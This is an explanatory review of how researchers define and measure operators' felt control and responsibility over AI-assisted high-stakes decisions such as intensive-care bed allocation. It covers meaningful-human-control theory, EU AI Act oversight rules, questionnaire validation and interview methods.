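# Measuring perceived human control and responsibility in AI-assisted high-stakes decisions

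## What does it mean to feel in control of a decision that an AI advises on?

Perceived control is how much a person reports being able to determine a decision or its outcome. Researchers study it in high-stakes work, such as emergency dispatch, organ allocation or intensive care, where a decision-support system gives information or a recommendation and a person makes the decision. They often ask about moral responsibility too, because the person who decides usually has to answer for the result. The field is small, and several of its central studies are simulations with few participants and simple rule-based software, so they support only limited conclusions.

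In a hypothetical case, a doctor on a night shift has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. One is 48 and has severe pneumonia. The other is 70 and has sepsis after abdominal surgery. A decision-support system estimates each patient's chance of survival with and without intensive care, and recommends giving the bed to the younger patient. The doctor has about two minutes to decide. She reads the screen and gives the younger patient the bed. This is an allocation decision, a decision about who receives a scarce resource. The doctor is the operator, the person who works with the system and makes or supervises the decision. Whether she was in control of the decision depends on what "control" means.

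### Four senses of control

Formal authority is the right to decide. For example, a doctor on duty has formal authority if hospital policy lets her make the decision and reject any recommendation from the AI. A researcher can establish this from documents without speaking to her.

Practical ability is whether the doctor could really have decided otherwise. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) defines ability to include both the competence to perceive a situation, analyse information, choose and act, and resources such as tools and time. One of its examples is an automated car that alerts its driver to a danger at the last second. The driver still has the right to steer but can do little in the time left. The doctor is in a similar position because she has only two minutes and cannot see what lies behind the survival estimates.

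A doctor's actual influence over a decision is the difference her judgement made to it. Suppose she has one intensive-care bed for two patients, and the system recommends giving it to the younger one. If she leaned towards the older patient before seeing the recommendation and then followed it, the system changed her decision. If she already favoured the younger patient, she would have made the same choice without the system. The two cases look identical from outside, so a researcher can learn almost nothing about influence from a single case of agreement. Researchers need comparisons, for instance between her choices before and after the advice, or cases in which they have planted wrong advice. Influence over the decision also differs from influence over the outcome, since the younger patient may die even in intensive care.

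The feeling of control is what she reports when asked, and it can differ from the other three. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. Such a manager could sincerely report full control. A doctor who studies both files for an hour and overrides the system may report very little control because there was only one bed. Her low rating would then reflect the shortage of beds rather than the AI, which makes such ratings hard to use for judging a design. Experiments are needed to find out how closely felt and actual control match.

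### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

The most influential account of what control should mean comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They intended it to apply beyond weapons to any activity that puts life and physical integrity at stake, including healthcare.

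On this account, a person can be "in the loop" without having meaningful control over a decision. They may lack the information or the options to make any difference, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Even a substantial causal contribution is not enough if the person cannot respond appropriately or does not understand what the system can really do. The doctor's click causes the admission, but the click alone does not put the decision under meaningful human control.

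For the positive part of their account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that led to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against acting would prevent the action in a broad enough range of circumstances. The process must also be the person's own, rather than the result of brainwashing, for example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

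The tracking condition requires the decision-making system, people and software together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently to match if the morally relevant facts had been different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background failed this test, and it gave the wrong answer when shown a husky in snow. Triage software trained on past admissions could fail in the same way, by making the same recommendation even if the younger patient had refused ventilation in writing. The doctor and software together would still track that reason if the doctor noticed the refusal and overrode the recommendation, but not if she had no time to look.

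The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may be those of designers, legislators or policymakers. A system that strictly applied a national triage guideline could therefore satisfy the tracking condition even if the doctor using it disagreed and felt powerless. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee a good decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon serves the commander's reasons, the commander is plainly culpable, and both conditions hold.

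The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects. For example, the developers of the survival model may know its limits well but regard bed allocation as the doctors' business, while the doctors accept that the decision is theirs but overrate the model. Then nobody satisfies the condition, and the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly answer.

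Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be incapable of driving carefully when they crash, yet they are responsible for having chosen to drink. By the same logic, operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. For the doctor, the check belongs in training and preparation, because two minutes at the bedside is too late.

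Both conditions depend heavily on reasons, and reasons do not always favour one option. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this possibility has received little discussion and creates problems for both tracking and tracing. Choosing which of two patients gets the only bed is close to a textbook case. The younger patient may have more years to gain while the older one is sicker, and possibly no weighing of these considerations favours either patient. If so, there is no uniquely correct recommendation against which to test the system, and the doctor can give good reasons for her choice but none that shows the alternative to be worse.

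A more practical complaint is that the concept remains hard to apply. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that it still offers too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems and that interpretations of it have diverged. Research on automated driving has come closest to a measure. Calvert describes a model from that field that divides the system into driver, vehicle and traffic environment and scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Researchers who study triage have instead split the concept into subjective control (the control the operator experiences), normative control (compliance with guidelines) and moral control (agreement with the operator's own values).

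### Four properties for designers

To make tracking and tracing usable for engineers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties of a system in which people and software act together. The right-hand column below applies these properties to the intensive-care bed.

| Property | What it requires | The intensive-care bed |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | Designers define the situations in which the system can work and morally ought to work, and keep it within them. | The hospital lets the system advise on acutely ill adults, but not on patients who have chosen palliative care. |
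| Compatible representations | People and software work from compatible pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits. | The doctor knows that "benefit" on the screen means survival to discharge and ignores years of life gained. |
| Ability and authority | The relevant people have both the right and the means to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility. | The doctor may override the recommendation and has the time and information to judge whether she should. |
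| Explicit links | Anyone who investigates can connect what the system did to decisions by people who knew that they were responsible. | Records show who chose the survival model, who approved its use and who accepted the recommendation. |

The ability-and-authority property matters most for measurement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take its core from earlier work on human–machine systems, and one can write it as an ordering:

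responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have authority over, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. The doctor has full authority and, under hospital policy, full responsibility, but her ability is too small to match either. More time, better training or a smaller share of the blame would help. An override button would not, because it adds authority, which she already has. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against making the operator a scapegoat when something goes wrong, and add that people can lose ability when they stop doing a task themselves.

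The group derived these properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with automated vehicles and AI-based hiring. They are design requirements, not experimental findings. In the group's view, a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. How much of each property is enough remains an open question, so there is no agreed questionnaire score above which control counts as meaningful.

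### Felt, attributed and deserved responsibility

Like "in control", "responsible" has several meanings. Felt responsibility is how morally responsible the doctor says she is. Attributed responsibility is how responsible other people hold her, whether the older patient's family, her colleagues or a court. Deserved responsibility is how responsible they ought to hold her. A questionnaire for doctors measures felt responsibility and a survey of the public can measure attributed responsibility, but no survey can settle deserved responsibility, which takes an argument about what she did, what she could have done and what she knew.

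Arguments about responsibility usually rely on two conditions. Under the causal condition, the doctor must have contributed to the outcome, by acting or by failing to act when she could have. Under the epistemic condition, she must have known, or been in a position to know, what she was doing and what might follow. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also include awareness of one's own responsibility at the time of the decision. The doctor's click meets the causal condition only in a minimal sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well as a causal role.

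Suppose the survival model underestimates the chances of patients who have just had surgery, and the older patient dies on the ward. If the training material explained the flaw and the doctor didn't know about it because she skipped the training, responsibility traces back to that choice. If people at the manufacturer knew about the flaw and didn't disclose it, responsibility traces to them. The managers who set staffing levels that left her only two minutes also contributed. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which it becomes harder to determine who is responsible for a decision's consequences as more people contribute to it. How responsible the doctor feels may not match how responsible she is. She may feel guilty for years about a death she had no means of preventing.

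### Why anyone measures the feeling

The tracing condition gives researchers one reason to collect people's feelings about control and responsibility, even though those feelings can be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite earlier work suggesting that reliance on computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility. They conclude that a system may fall outside meaningful human control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duties. They want people in the chain who are motivated to prevent harm beforehand, and they call for psychological research into when operators are able and willing to do their part. If the doctor does not see the decision as her own, there is reason to doubt that the tracing condition holds. Her seeing it as her own is weaker evidence that the condition does hold, because she may still misunderstand the model.

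Staff welfare is another reason. Moral load is the reported burden of making morally difficult choices. It may be high for a doctor who feels fully answerable but barely able to act, even when every allocation is defensible.

The law adds a third. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The first two paragraphs of Article 14 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 14*) require a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the fourth paragraph (European Commission, *Article 14*), overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to interpret that output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Because these requirements concern what overseers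 understand and can do, a high score for felt control cannot demonstrate compliance, although a low one would give a hospital good reason to check whether its override works in practice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply such systems, because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

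Emergency triage systems count as high-risk under the Act. Annex III, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" alongside systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch first responders. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two legal routes to that status. A triage system is high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products in Annex I if it qualifies as a medical device and meets the further conditions of Article 6(1), and under Annex III if it is not a medical device. The classification still applies when a human makes the decision, and a provider cannot avoid it simply by requiring human involvement.

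The classification is less clear for a system that ranks patients for an intensive-care bed, because the draft's examples for emergency services do not include one. They treat a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, but not one that estimates healing time for bed management. Software that predicts survival from clinical data seems more likely to fall under the medical-device route, but that would depend on its intended purpose. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so the final wording may differ.

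The oversight duty does not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, so a triage tool on the medical-device route has eight months longer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to delays in setting up governance and conformity assessment in the member states.

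### Terms used in measurement

To learn what the doctor felt, a researcher has to ask her, usually with a Likert scale. The doctor rates how much she agrees with a statement such as "I was in control of this decision", often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers commonly average the answers to several related statements.

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, and if its statements about the same thing draw similar answers. It is valid to the extent that it measures what its makers intend. The doctor's ratings could be perfectly consistent and still reflect her frustration at the shortage of beds rather than how much control she felt.

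In a within-subjects design, every participant completes every condition, for example allocating beds once with the system and once without it, so researchers can compare each person with themselves. Earlier rounds can affect later ones, so researchers usually vary the order between participants.

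## Which questionnaires exist, and have they been validated?

Several questionnaires measure control, agency and autonomy. Of those compared below, the one with the strongest statistical support covers people's actions in general. Questionnaires about decisions made with an AI have been tested much less. In 2021, the researchers who ran the triage studies wrote that no standardised, validated questionnaire existed for control in teams of people and AI agents.

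Much of the evidence on how people work with AI nevertheless comes from users' own ratings. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, reviewed research from fields where a failure can kill or seriously injure people. They found that researchers mostly measured the interaction through users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, that the field had no single term for this interaction, and that some terms had several meanings. Two questionnaires with "autonomy" in their titles may therefore measure different things, and readers can only tell by reading the statements that people rated.

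Only two of the instruments in the table below come from research on AI. Yildiz's *The Human in Command* (2021) introduces the Human Moral Autonomy Survey, designed for users of a decision-support tool. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, by Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), uses four single statements in an experiment on reporting illegal online content. Psychologists developed three others to study the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects. *The Sense of Agency Scale*, by Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), measures general beliefs about the sense of agency. *Developing the Sense of Agency Rating Scale (SOARS)*, by Polito, Barnier and Woody, measures how it changes under hypnosis. Di Plinio, Arno and Ebisch (2024) include it in a broader inventory of the sense of self. The last row covers work-autonomy items from research on job design.

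| Instrument | What respondents rate | Items | Who answered | Evidence of reliability and validity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Moral Autonomy Survey (Yildiz) | Their autonomy when using one decision-support tool | 24 on experience, 6 on importance | 11 professionals at two hospitals and a consulting firm | Pilot interviews; the answers did not show the planned structure | Far too few respondents |
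| Sense of Agency Scale (Tapal and colleagues) | General beliefs about controlling their own actions | 11 | 236 people from a student pool, then 408 adults | Same two factors in both samples; fairly stable over two months | No reference to any particular decision |
| Sense of Agency Rating Scale (Polito and colleagues) | Changes in agency during hypnosis | Two subscales | 370 people, then 113 | Same two factors in both samples | Designed for hypnosis |
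| Inventory of the sense of self (Di Plinio and colleagues) | Lasting and momentary identity and agency | 25 | Two population samples | Separate factor for momentary agency | Designed to study selfhood, not decisions |
| Content-reporting items (Sekwenz and colleagues) | Control, responsibility, following the AI, ease of override | 4 | Participants in an experiment with 450 people | One item per concept, so no internal consistency to calculate | One rating covers both good and bad advice |
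| Work-autonomy items | Freedom over schedule, methods and decisions in a job | Varies | Employees in many occupations | Concerns whole jobs | A good overall rating can hide one constrained decision |

Studies of triage (with eight statements), drone oversight, firefighting and driving have used items of their own.

### The Human Moral Autonomy Survey

Yildiz's survey comes closest to the case of the doctor with one free bed, because it was meant for professionals including intensive-care specialists. It was part of a TU Delft master's thesis about Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT), a decision-support tool from the university start-up Councyl.

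BAIT models the judgement of a group of experts. Each expert chooses between invented cases, 20 to 40 times, and a statistical model estimates how much weight the group gives to each criterion. For an intensive-care bed, one criterion might be the patient's age. When a new case comes in, the model gives each option *i* a score, *V*ᵢ, by multiplying the value of every criterion by its weight and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

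P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

The user sees the weights and an estimate of the percentage of experts who would admit the patient. A figure of 80 per cent means that about four in five experts would probably admit the patient, not that the patient has an 80 per cent chance of survival.

Yildiz defines morally autonomous people as those who have both the responsibility and the authority for moral supervision of the situation and the tool. Moral supervision means recognising the situation, identifying its moral dimension and deciding how significant that dimension is. To make this measurable, Yildiz used a 1998 paper by van den Hoven, one of the two philosophers who proposed the tracking and tracing conditions. Van den Hoven described how people can lose their moral autonomy when they work with a computer system. Their ability to question the system is weakened because they cannot inspect it,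 it may contain errors, and they have to decide under pressure.

Yildiz divided these conditions into twelve parts and wrote items for five of them: access to information about the system, the ability to trace its advice, the opportunity to consult colleagues, the development of human expertise, and critical questioning. A sixth set of items measures moral autonomy directly. Each set has four statements about the user's experience and one about the topic's importance, all rated on a five-point Likert scale.

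The four direct statements on autonomy show how hard it is to separate related concepts. Respondents rate whether they can still take responsibility for their choices, whether they feel limited in choosing, whether they regard the advice as non-binding, and whether using the model leaves their moral responsibility undiminished. The last statement is closer to deserved than to felt responsibility. A doctor may accept that she is fully answerable for a death without feeling responsible for it. Averaging the four ratings would mix her feelings with her opinion about her moral responsibility.

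The seven parts without items include time pressure and every kind of error. These may matter most for a doctor with two minutes to decide and a flawed survival model. Yildiz chose the topics that do have items partly because they were easier to measure and partly because they matched benefits that Councyl claimed for its tool. Councyl also provided one of the thesis supervisors. This doesn't make the items wrong, but it means a high total score is weak evidence of control in an emergency.

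Before sending out the survey, Yildiz interviewed staff at the consulting firm Deloitte, which had used BAIT to model its choice of public tenders, and a specialist at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital that had tried it for intensive-care admissions. The specialist saw no threat to his moral autonomy as long as the tool only supported him. OLVG had not yet put BAIT into use, so his colleagues could rate only what they expected of it or had seen in the pilot.

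Eleven experts, about a quarter of those invited, answered the survey. On average, they rated their experience of the tool about 3.85 out of 5 and the importance of the topics about 4.4. The invited experts had taken part in the choice experiments, so the model's advice partly reflected their own judgement. A doctor who receives the same advice based on strangers' judgement might feel less free to reject it.

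Yildiz then checked whether the answers fell into the six planned groups, using principal component analysis, which finds sets of items that people tend to answer alike and summarises each set as a component. Two standard preliminary checks showed that the data were unsuitable for this analysis, as Yildiz had expected with so few respondents. Yildiz ran it anyway and found six components, none of which matched a planned group. Together they captured 86 per cent of the variation in the answers, which is unremarkable because ten components can always reproduce all of the variation among 11 respondents.

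Yildiz kept 15 statements that seemed to belong together, repeated the analysis and renamed the components. Their internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. Alpha approaches 1 when people answer a set of statements very consistently, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. But Yildiz chose and tested the statements using answers from the same 11 people. Twenty-four statements form 276 pairs, and even if everyone had answered at random, roughly 14 of those pairs would have correlations above 0.6 or below -0.6. Keeping the pairs that happen to match is enough to produce high alphas.

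Yildiz acknowledges that the sample cannot provide conclusive evidence, so calling the shortened version validated goes too far. The 15-item version and its component names have no firm basis yet, but the original 24 statements are a useful source of items for a larger study.

### The Sense of Agency Scale

Tapal and colleagues had far more data. They wrote 36 statements about the experience of acting and had 236 people from a student pool in Haifa rate them from 1 to 7. They kept 13 statements, partly for their clarity and for how the answers varied and correlated. Two factors, or underlying qualities, explained the answers to these 13 better than the single factor the team had expected. The two factors are positive agency, with items such as "I am in full control of what I do", and negative agency, with items such as "My actions just happen without my intention".

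The two factors correlated at only −0.39. People who reject the idea that they are helpless do not necessarily claim much control, so reverse-scoring the negative items and averaging them with the positive ones would lose information. An AI study could lose information in the same way if it treated "I was just following the system" as the reverse of "I was in control".

Tapal and colleagues dropped two statements that related to both factors. They gave the remaining 11 statements to 408 adults from an Israeli online panel and found the same two factors again. Reliability, on a coefficient similar to alpha, was 0.80 for positive and 0.75 for negative agency. After two months, 91 of the original students answered again, and their scores correlated at 0.78 and 0.74 with their earlier ones. The weakest result was one index of how well the two-factor model fitted the data, which was 0.83, below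 the 0.90 researchers usually want. Tapal and colleagues argue that this index is uninformative for data like theirs, and another common index was satisfactory.

They also checked whether the scale merely duplicated older ones. People with more positive agency were less likely to believe that outside forces determine what happens to them, but the correlation was a modest −0.35, so the scale seems to measure something distinct. *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* (2023) found the same two factors among 517 German speakers. It also reports that the reliability of a French version was only 0.65 for positive agency and 0.53 for negative agency, so a good result in one language does not guarantee the same in another.

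The scale is difficult to use in a study of decisions made with an AI because it is meant to measure a person's overall view of their own agency, and its items refer to no specific action. Suppose a hospital changes its software so that doctors can no longer reject its recommendations about beds. A doctor there loses most of her control over beds, but she still decides what to say to patients, which tests to order and when to go home. She might well give the same answer to "I am in full control of what I do" as she did the week before. Stability over two months is a strength in a measure of general beliefs, but a study of one decision needs a measure that changes when the decision does.

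The scale can still help researchers compare groups. Some people may report high control whatever software they use. If one group of doctors uses a new system and another does not, the researcher can use their general scores to check whether the groups already differed. This check matters less in a within-subjects design.

Psychologists usually measure the sense of agency over a particular action by asking people about it directly afterwards. According to *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale*, they may ask how much control people had over an effect, how sure they are that they caused it, or whether they feel responsible for it. Intentional binding is an indirect method in which people judge the time between an action and its effect. The interval tends to seem shorter when they experience more agency. Tapal and colleagues describe an aircraft-navigation task in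 which this shortening varied with how much manual control the operators believed they had. They also note that direct ratings and indirect measures have often failed to correlate. Intentional binding would be hard to use for the intensive-care bed, because it depends on effects that follow an action almost at once, and whether a patient survives may take days to become clear.

The scale by Polito and colleagues is tied to a specific experience, hypnosis. Its two factors are involuntariness and effortlessness. Both words could describe accepting a recommendation with one click, so the items are a possible source of ideas, but someone would have to test them again with operators. Di Plinio and colleagues separate a person's lasting sense of self from the momentary one, in which they found three subfactors, state-identity, state-agency and state-technology. Their inventory appeared after the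 triage researchers described the gap in 2021, but it does not fill that gap because it covers selfhood rather than control in a team.

### Work-autonomy items

Job-design researchers study how a job's design affects the people who do it, and have long used questionnaire items about autonomy at work. These items typically distinguish freedom over when to do the work, how to do it and what to decide. All three apply to the doctor, who may or may not be able to postpone the decision until a colleague arrives, examine both patients before opening the software, and have the final say.

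The items normally refer to a whole job, though. A doctor could truthfully agree that her job gives her a lot of independence and still have almost none when she allocates a bed. A researcher can replace "in my job" with "in this decision", but that creates a new item. Any evidence that the old wording was reliable does not apply to a choice that took two minutes, because it comes from people who were thinking about months of work.

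In their original form, such items are suited to measuring gradual change. A hospital could use them before it introduces a decision-support system and again a year later. The answers might show a loss of freedom that ratings of single decisions miss, for example if managers begin to demand a written explanation every time a doctor rejects a recommendation. To attribute the change to the software, the hospital would also need to survey comparable wards that did not introduce it.

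### Single items in a content-reporting experiment

Sekwenz and colleagues measured each concept with only one statement. Their 450 participants had to find the two illegal posts in a simulated social-media feed of 12 and report each under the correct provision of German law. A third of them worked without AI. The AI showed another third a single recommended provision with a short justification, and showed the rest arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

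The questionnaire at the end included four statements, which participants rated from 1 to 7: they had felt in control of their reporting decisions, they had felt responsible for the outcomes, they had just been following the AI's suggestions, and they could easily override or ignore those suggestions. The team cites the Sense of Agency Scale as its source for measuring the sense of agency, but none of the four statements comes from that scale, so its reliability figures don't apply to them.

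These items concern the task that people have just completed, take less than a minute and measure control and responsibility separately. A doctor could answer four statements between two emergencies, but probably not thirty. The disadvantage is that each concept has only one item, so researchers cannot check an answer against a second one or tell from the data if someone has misread the statement about control.

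The wording also causes problems. The statement about following the AI contrasts it with making one's own decisions, so someone who thought carefully and then agreed with the advice has no obvious answer. For the statement about override, someone who never wanted to override the AI can only guess how easy it would have been. All four statements mention the AI, so they make no sense for the 150 people who worked without it. Participants gave their ratings at the end, so each rating covers both a decision with good advice and a decision with bad advice. To measure how wrong advice affects the feeling of control, a researcher would have to ask after every case.

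### Splitting "I felt in control" into separate items

Even a well-timed rating of "I felt in control" doesn't show why the person gave it. The following example for the intensive-care bed is hypothetical, and no one has tested its wording. The doctor rates each statement from 1 to 5.

| Part of control | Statement | What a low rating may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "I had the right to give the bed to either patient." | A rule or a senior colleague settles the matter. |
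| Time | "I had enough time to reach my own judgement." | There are too few staff, or the advice comes too late. |
| Information | "I knew enough to judge whether the recommendation was sound." | Records are missing, or the survival estimates come without reasons. |
| Ability to override | "I could have rejected the recommendation in practice." | The software makes it difficult, or colleagues would object. |

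It is better to report the four ratings separately, because two doctors with the same average can need different help. For example, one doctor might give ratings of 5, 1, 2 and 4, in the order of the table, and another 2, 4, 4 and 2. Both average 3. The first has full authority to decide but too little time and information to use it. The second knows what she would do but lacks the authority and the practical means. An extra minute and a better display would help the first doctor but do little for the second.

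Keeping "I felt in control" as a fifth statement also makes sense, because with enough answers researchers could work out which of the four parts best predicts the overall feeling. A sixth statement, on whether there were enough beds for a real choice, would help separate the effect of the shortage from that of the software.

### What validation would take

Before any statistics, a researcher interviews a few doctors, asking them to read each statement, explain in their own words what it means and describe how they arrived at their rating. One doctor might take "I could have rejected the recommendation in practice" to mean that the screen had a button for rejecting it, and another that her head of department would have accepted the rejection. If doctors interpret a statement this differently, it needs rewriting, even if people answer it consistently. Tapal and colleagues asked their first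 40 respondents whether the items were clear, and the German team asked eight people. Yildiz's interviews dealt more with the concepts. One question was what users thought of their moral responsibility when using BAIT. The answers show users' views but not how they would interpret a given statement.

Factor analysis then tests whether items that are supposed to measure the same thing really do belong together. It treats the answer to each item *j* as a weighted sum of a few underlying factors plus an error:

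Xⱼ = aⱼ₁F₁ + aⱼ₂F₂ + … + aⱼₘFₘ + eⱼ

The weights, called loadings, show how strongly an item relates to each factor. Under Yildiz's rule, an item should load above 0.5 on one factor and below 0.3 on all the others. "I am the author of my actions" did not meet that standard in the study by Tapal and colleagues. It loaded at 0.44 on positive agency and −0.39 on negative agency, and they dropped it and one other item.

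This test suits several statements that express one feeling, such as "I felt in control", "The decision was mine" and "I determined who got the bed". It does not suit the four items in the illustration, because authority, time, information and the ability to override each contribute to control, and a doctor can have plenty of one and none of another. Low correlations between these items would not be a flaw in the questionnaire. If a team dropped the item on time because it correlated poorly with the others, the questionnaire would no longer capture what the first doctor needed to report.

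Recruiting enough respondents is a serious obstacle to validation. The German team planned its study around a recommendation of 20 respondents per item for an exploratory factor analysis and at least 200 respondents for one that tests a known structure. At 20 per item, the Human Moral Autonomy Survey would need 480 respondents for its 24 statements on experience. Few hospitals have that many people who allocate intensive-care beds, so researchers would have to recruit from many hospitals or use fewer items.

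Questionnaires about general beliefs are easy to retest, because people can answer them again after two months. Ratings of a single decision are harder to retest. If a doctor rates her decision again a month later, she may know by then that the patient died, and that knowledge can change how much control she remembers having. Researchers can instead use recorded or simulated cases and give her an equivalent case after a few weeks, with the same time limit and the same quality of advice. Her two ratings should be similar. If they differ widely, the questionnaire is measuring something other than the conditions of the decision, perhaps her mood or how tired she was.

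A known-groups test checks whether scores differ between groups that should differ. Researchers could give some doctors two minutes to decide and others twenty, with the same rights and information. The rating for time should then differ clearly between the groups, and the rating for authority hardly at all. If the authority rating differs as well, the doctors are probably expressing a general like or dislike of the situation. The content-reporting experiment would allow a similar comparison. When the advice was wrong, 74 per cent of participants who saw arguments for and against chose the correct provision, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw a single recommendation. The single recommendation evidently swayed people more, so a good item on following the AI should get higher ratings in that group.

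Within each group, researchers can also compare the ratings with what individuals did. For example, they could plant wrong advice and see whether the people who accepted it report having followed the system. A weak correlation would show that no one should use the ratings as a measure of actual influence. It would not prove that the questionnaire is bad, because people can be sincerely wrong about what influenced them, and the questionnaire may record that mistaken feeling accurately.

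Comparisons between professions need a further check, because the same rating can mean different things in different jobs. An intensive-care doctor may be able to override a recommendation with one click, while a housing caseworker might have to write a justification and wait for a supervisor. If both rate their ability to override as 4, they may have very different standards for what counts as easy. Statisticians test for this by checking whether the items form the same factors in each group, whether the loadings are equal, and whether people with the same level of felt control give the same ratings. Averages can be safely compared only if all three hold. Yildiz found that the 11 respondents' answers clustered by organisation, but the sample is too small to show whether this reflects real differences between the hospitals and the consulting firm, different readings of the items, or chance.

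## How are interviews used to study control?

An interviewer can ask why a doctor gave "I felt in control" a low rating. One doctor may describe having only two minutes to choose between two patients, while another may say that the head of department expects staff to follow the system. Researchers can use these answers to learn what control consisted of in a particular decision. They have interviewed people after simulated triage and professionals who allocate scarce resources in the field. Interviews give little evidence of how common an experience is, and they cannot establish how much influence someone actually had.

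### Semi-structured interviews

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares questions but can change their order and follow up on topics that come up. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) describes 16 such interviews, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked participants about their job and experience, then about uses of AI they had encountered or heard of in their field. For each use, they asked how people worked with the tool and why they decided for or against using it.

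Open questions can bring up issues that a questionnaire's designer did not anticipate, and mixed views that a single satisfaction rating would hide. In *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, clinicians interviewed about software that recommends asthma treatment appreciated the recommendations but wanted to retain control. They also doubted whether the advice was appropriate, especially when they couldn't see how the system had produced it.

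People tend to answer general questions in general terms. A doctor who says "I always make the final decision" may be describing hospital policy or the kind of doctor she wants to be, rather than what she does. It is harder to answer this way when the interviewer asks about one particular decision.

### Thinking aloud during the decision

Researchers can also ask people to say what they are thinking while they decide. The participant gets to know the task, works through several cases while talking, and usually answers questions at the end. The researcher records the participant's voice and often the screen, and later sorts the transcript by topic.

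*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) applied this method to treatment decisions for sepsis. The 25 participants were clinical fellows, doctors who had completed their residency and were just beginning to make decisions on their own. Each made treatment decisions for four patient cases with different kinds of AI information. After each case, they said how confident they were and, if they had seen AI information, how useful it had been.

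Thinking aloud during a decision can show what a person thought before and after seeing an AI's advice. Suppose a doctor choosing which of two patients gets a bed says that the older one looks sicker and should have it, opens the AI's recommendation, and then says that the younger one probably makes more sense. Her words are evidence that the advice changed her mind. Her final choice and a rating of control would not show this. The evidence is incomplete because people do not say everything they think.

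Researchers try to interfere as little as possible. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians talked in their native Italian, and the researcher spoke only if they were silent for about ten seconds. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) gave ten oncologists no explicit prompts while they assessed software that predicts lung cancer relapse. This is a drawback for research on control, because a doctor may never mention whether she could have rejected the advice. Researchers can ask her about this in an interview straight afterwards.

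### Stimulated recall

In stimulated recall, the researcher records people at work, later shows them parts of the recording and asks what they were thinking. In *Using "Own-Point-of-View" Video and Stimulated Recall to Reveal Physician Thought Processes* (Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues, 2026), 11 emergency physicians each wore a head-mounted camera for two hours. The team chose 9 to 12 short clips per physician, wrote questions for each clip, and planned to play no more than ten minutes of video to leave most of the interview for talking. Interviews averaged 53 minutes.

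For decisions made on a computer, interviewers can use a replay of the session instead of the camera. *Reactive Writers* (2026) interviewed people who had just written a text with an opinionated AI assistant, and built each interview around a replay of the person's session. A hospital could record and replay the doctor's screen in the same way. If she remembers weighing both files carefully but the replay shows that she opened only one, the interviewer can ask about the difference.

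Recordings have shown that clinicians' accounts of how they make decisions can differ from what they do. *Getting under the skin of the primary care consultation* (Paskins, McHugh and Hassell, 2014) reviewed 28 publications on interviews in which people discuss recordings of their own consultations. In one of the studies, clinicians described the information they usually sought before making a decision, but videos showed that they had not always sought it. When they watched the videos, they could explain why. For instance, they had made assumptions about what the patient wanted.

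A neutral prompt, such as "What were you thinking then?", suggests fewer ideas to the person being interviewed, but the answer may include little about control. Doctors who commented on their videos without being asked a specific question usually focused on their own shortcomings. More specific questions produce more relevant answers, but they encourage people to work out an explanation on the spot.

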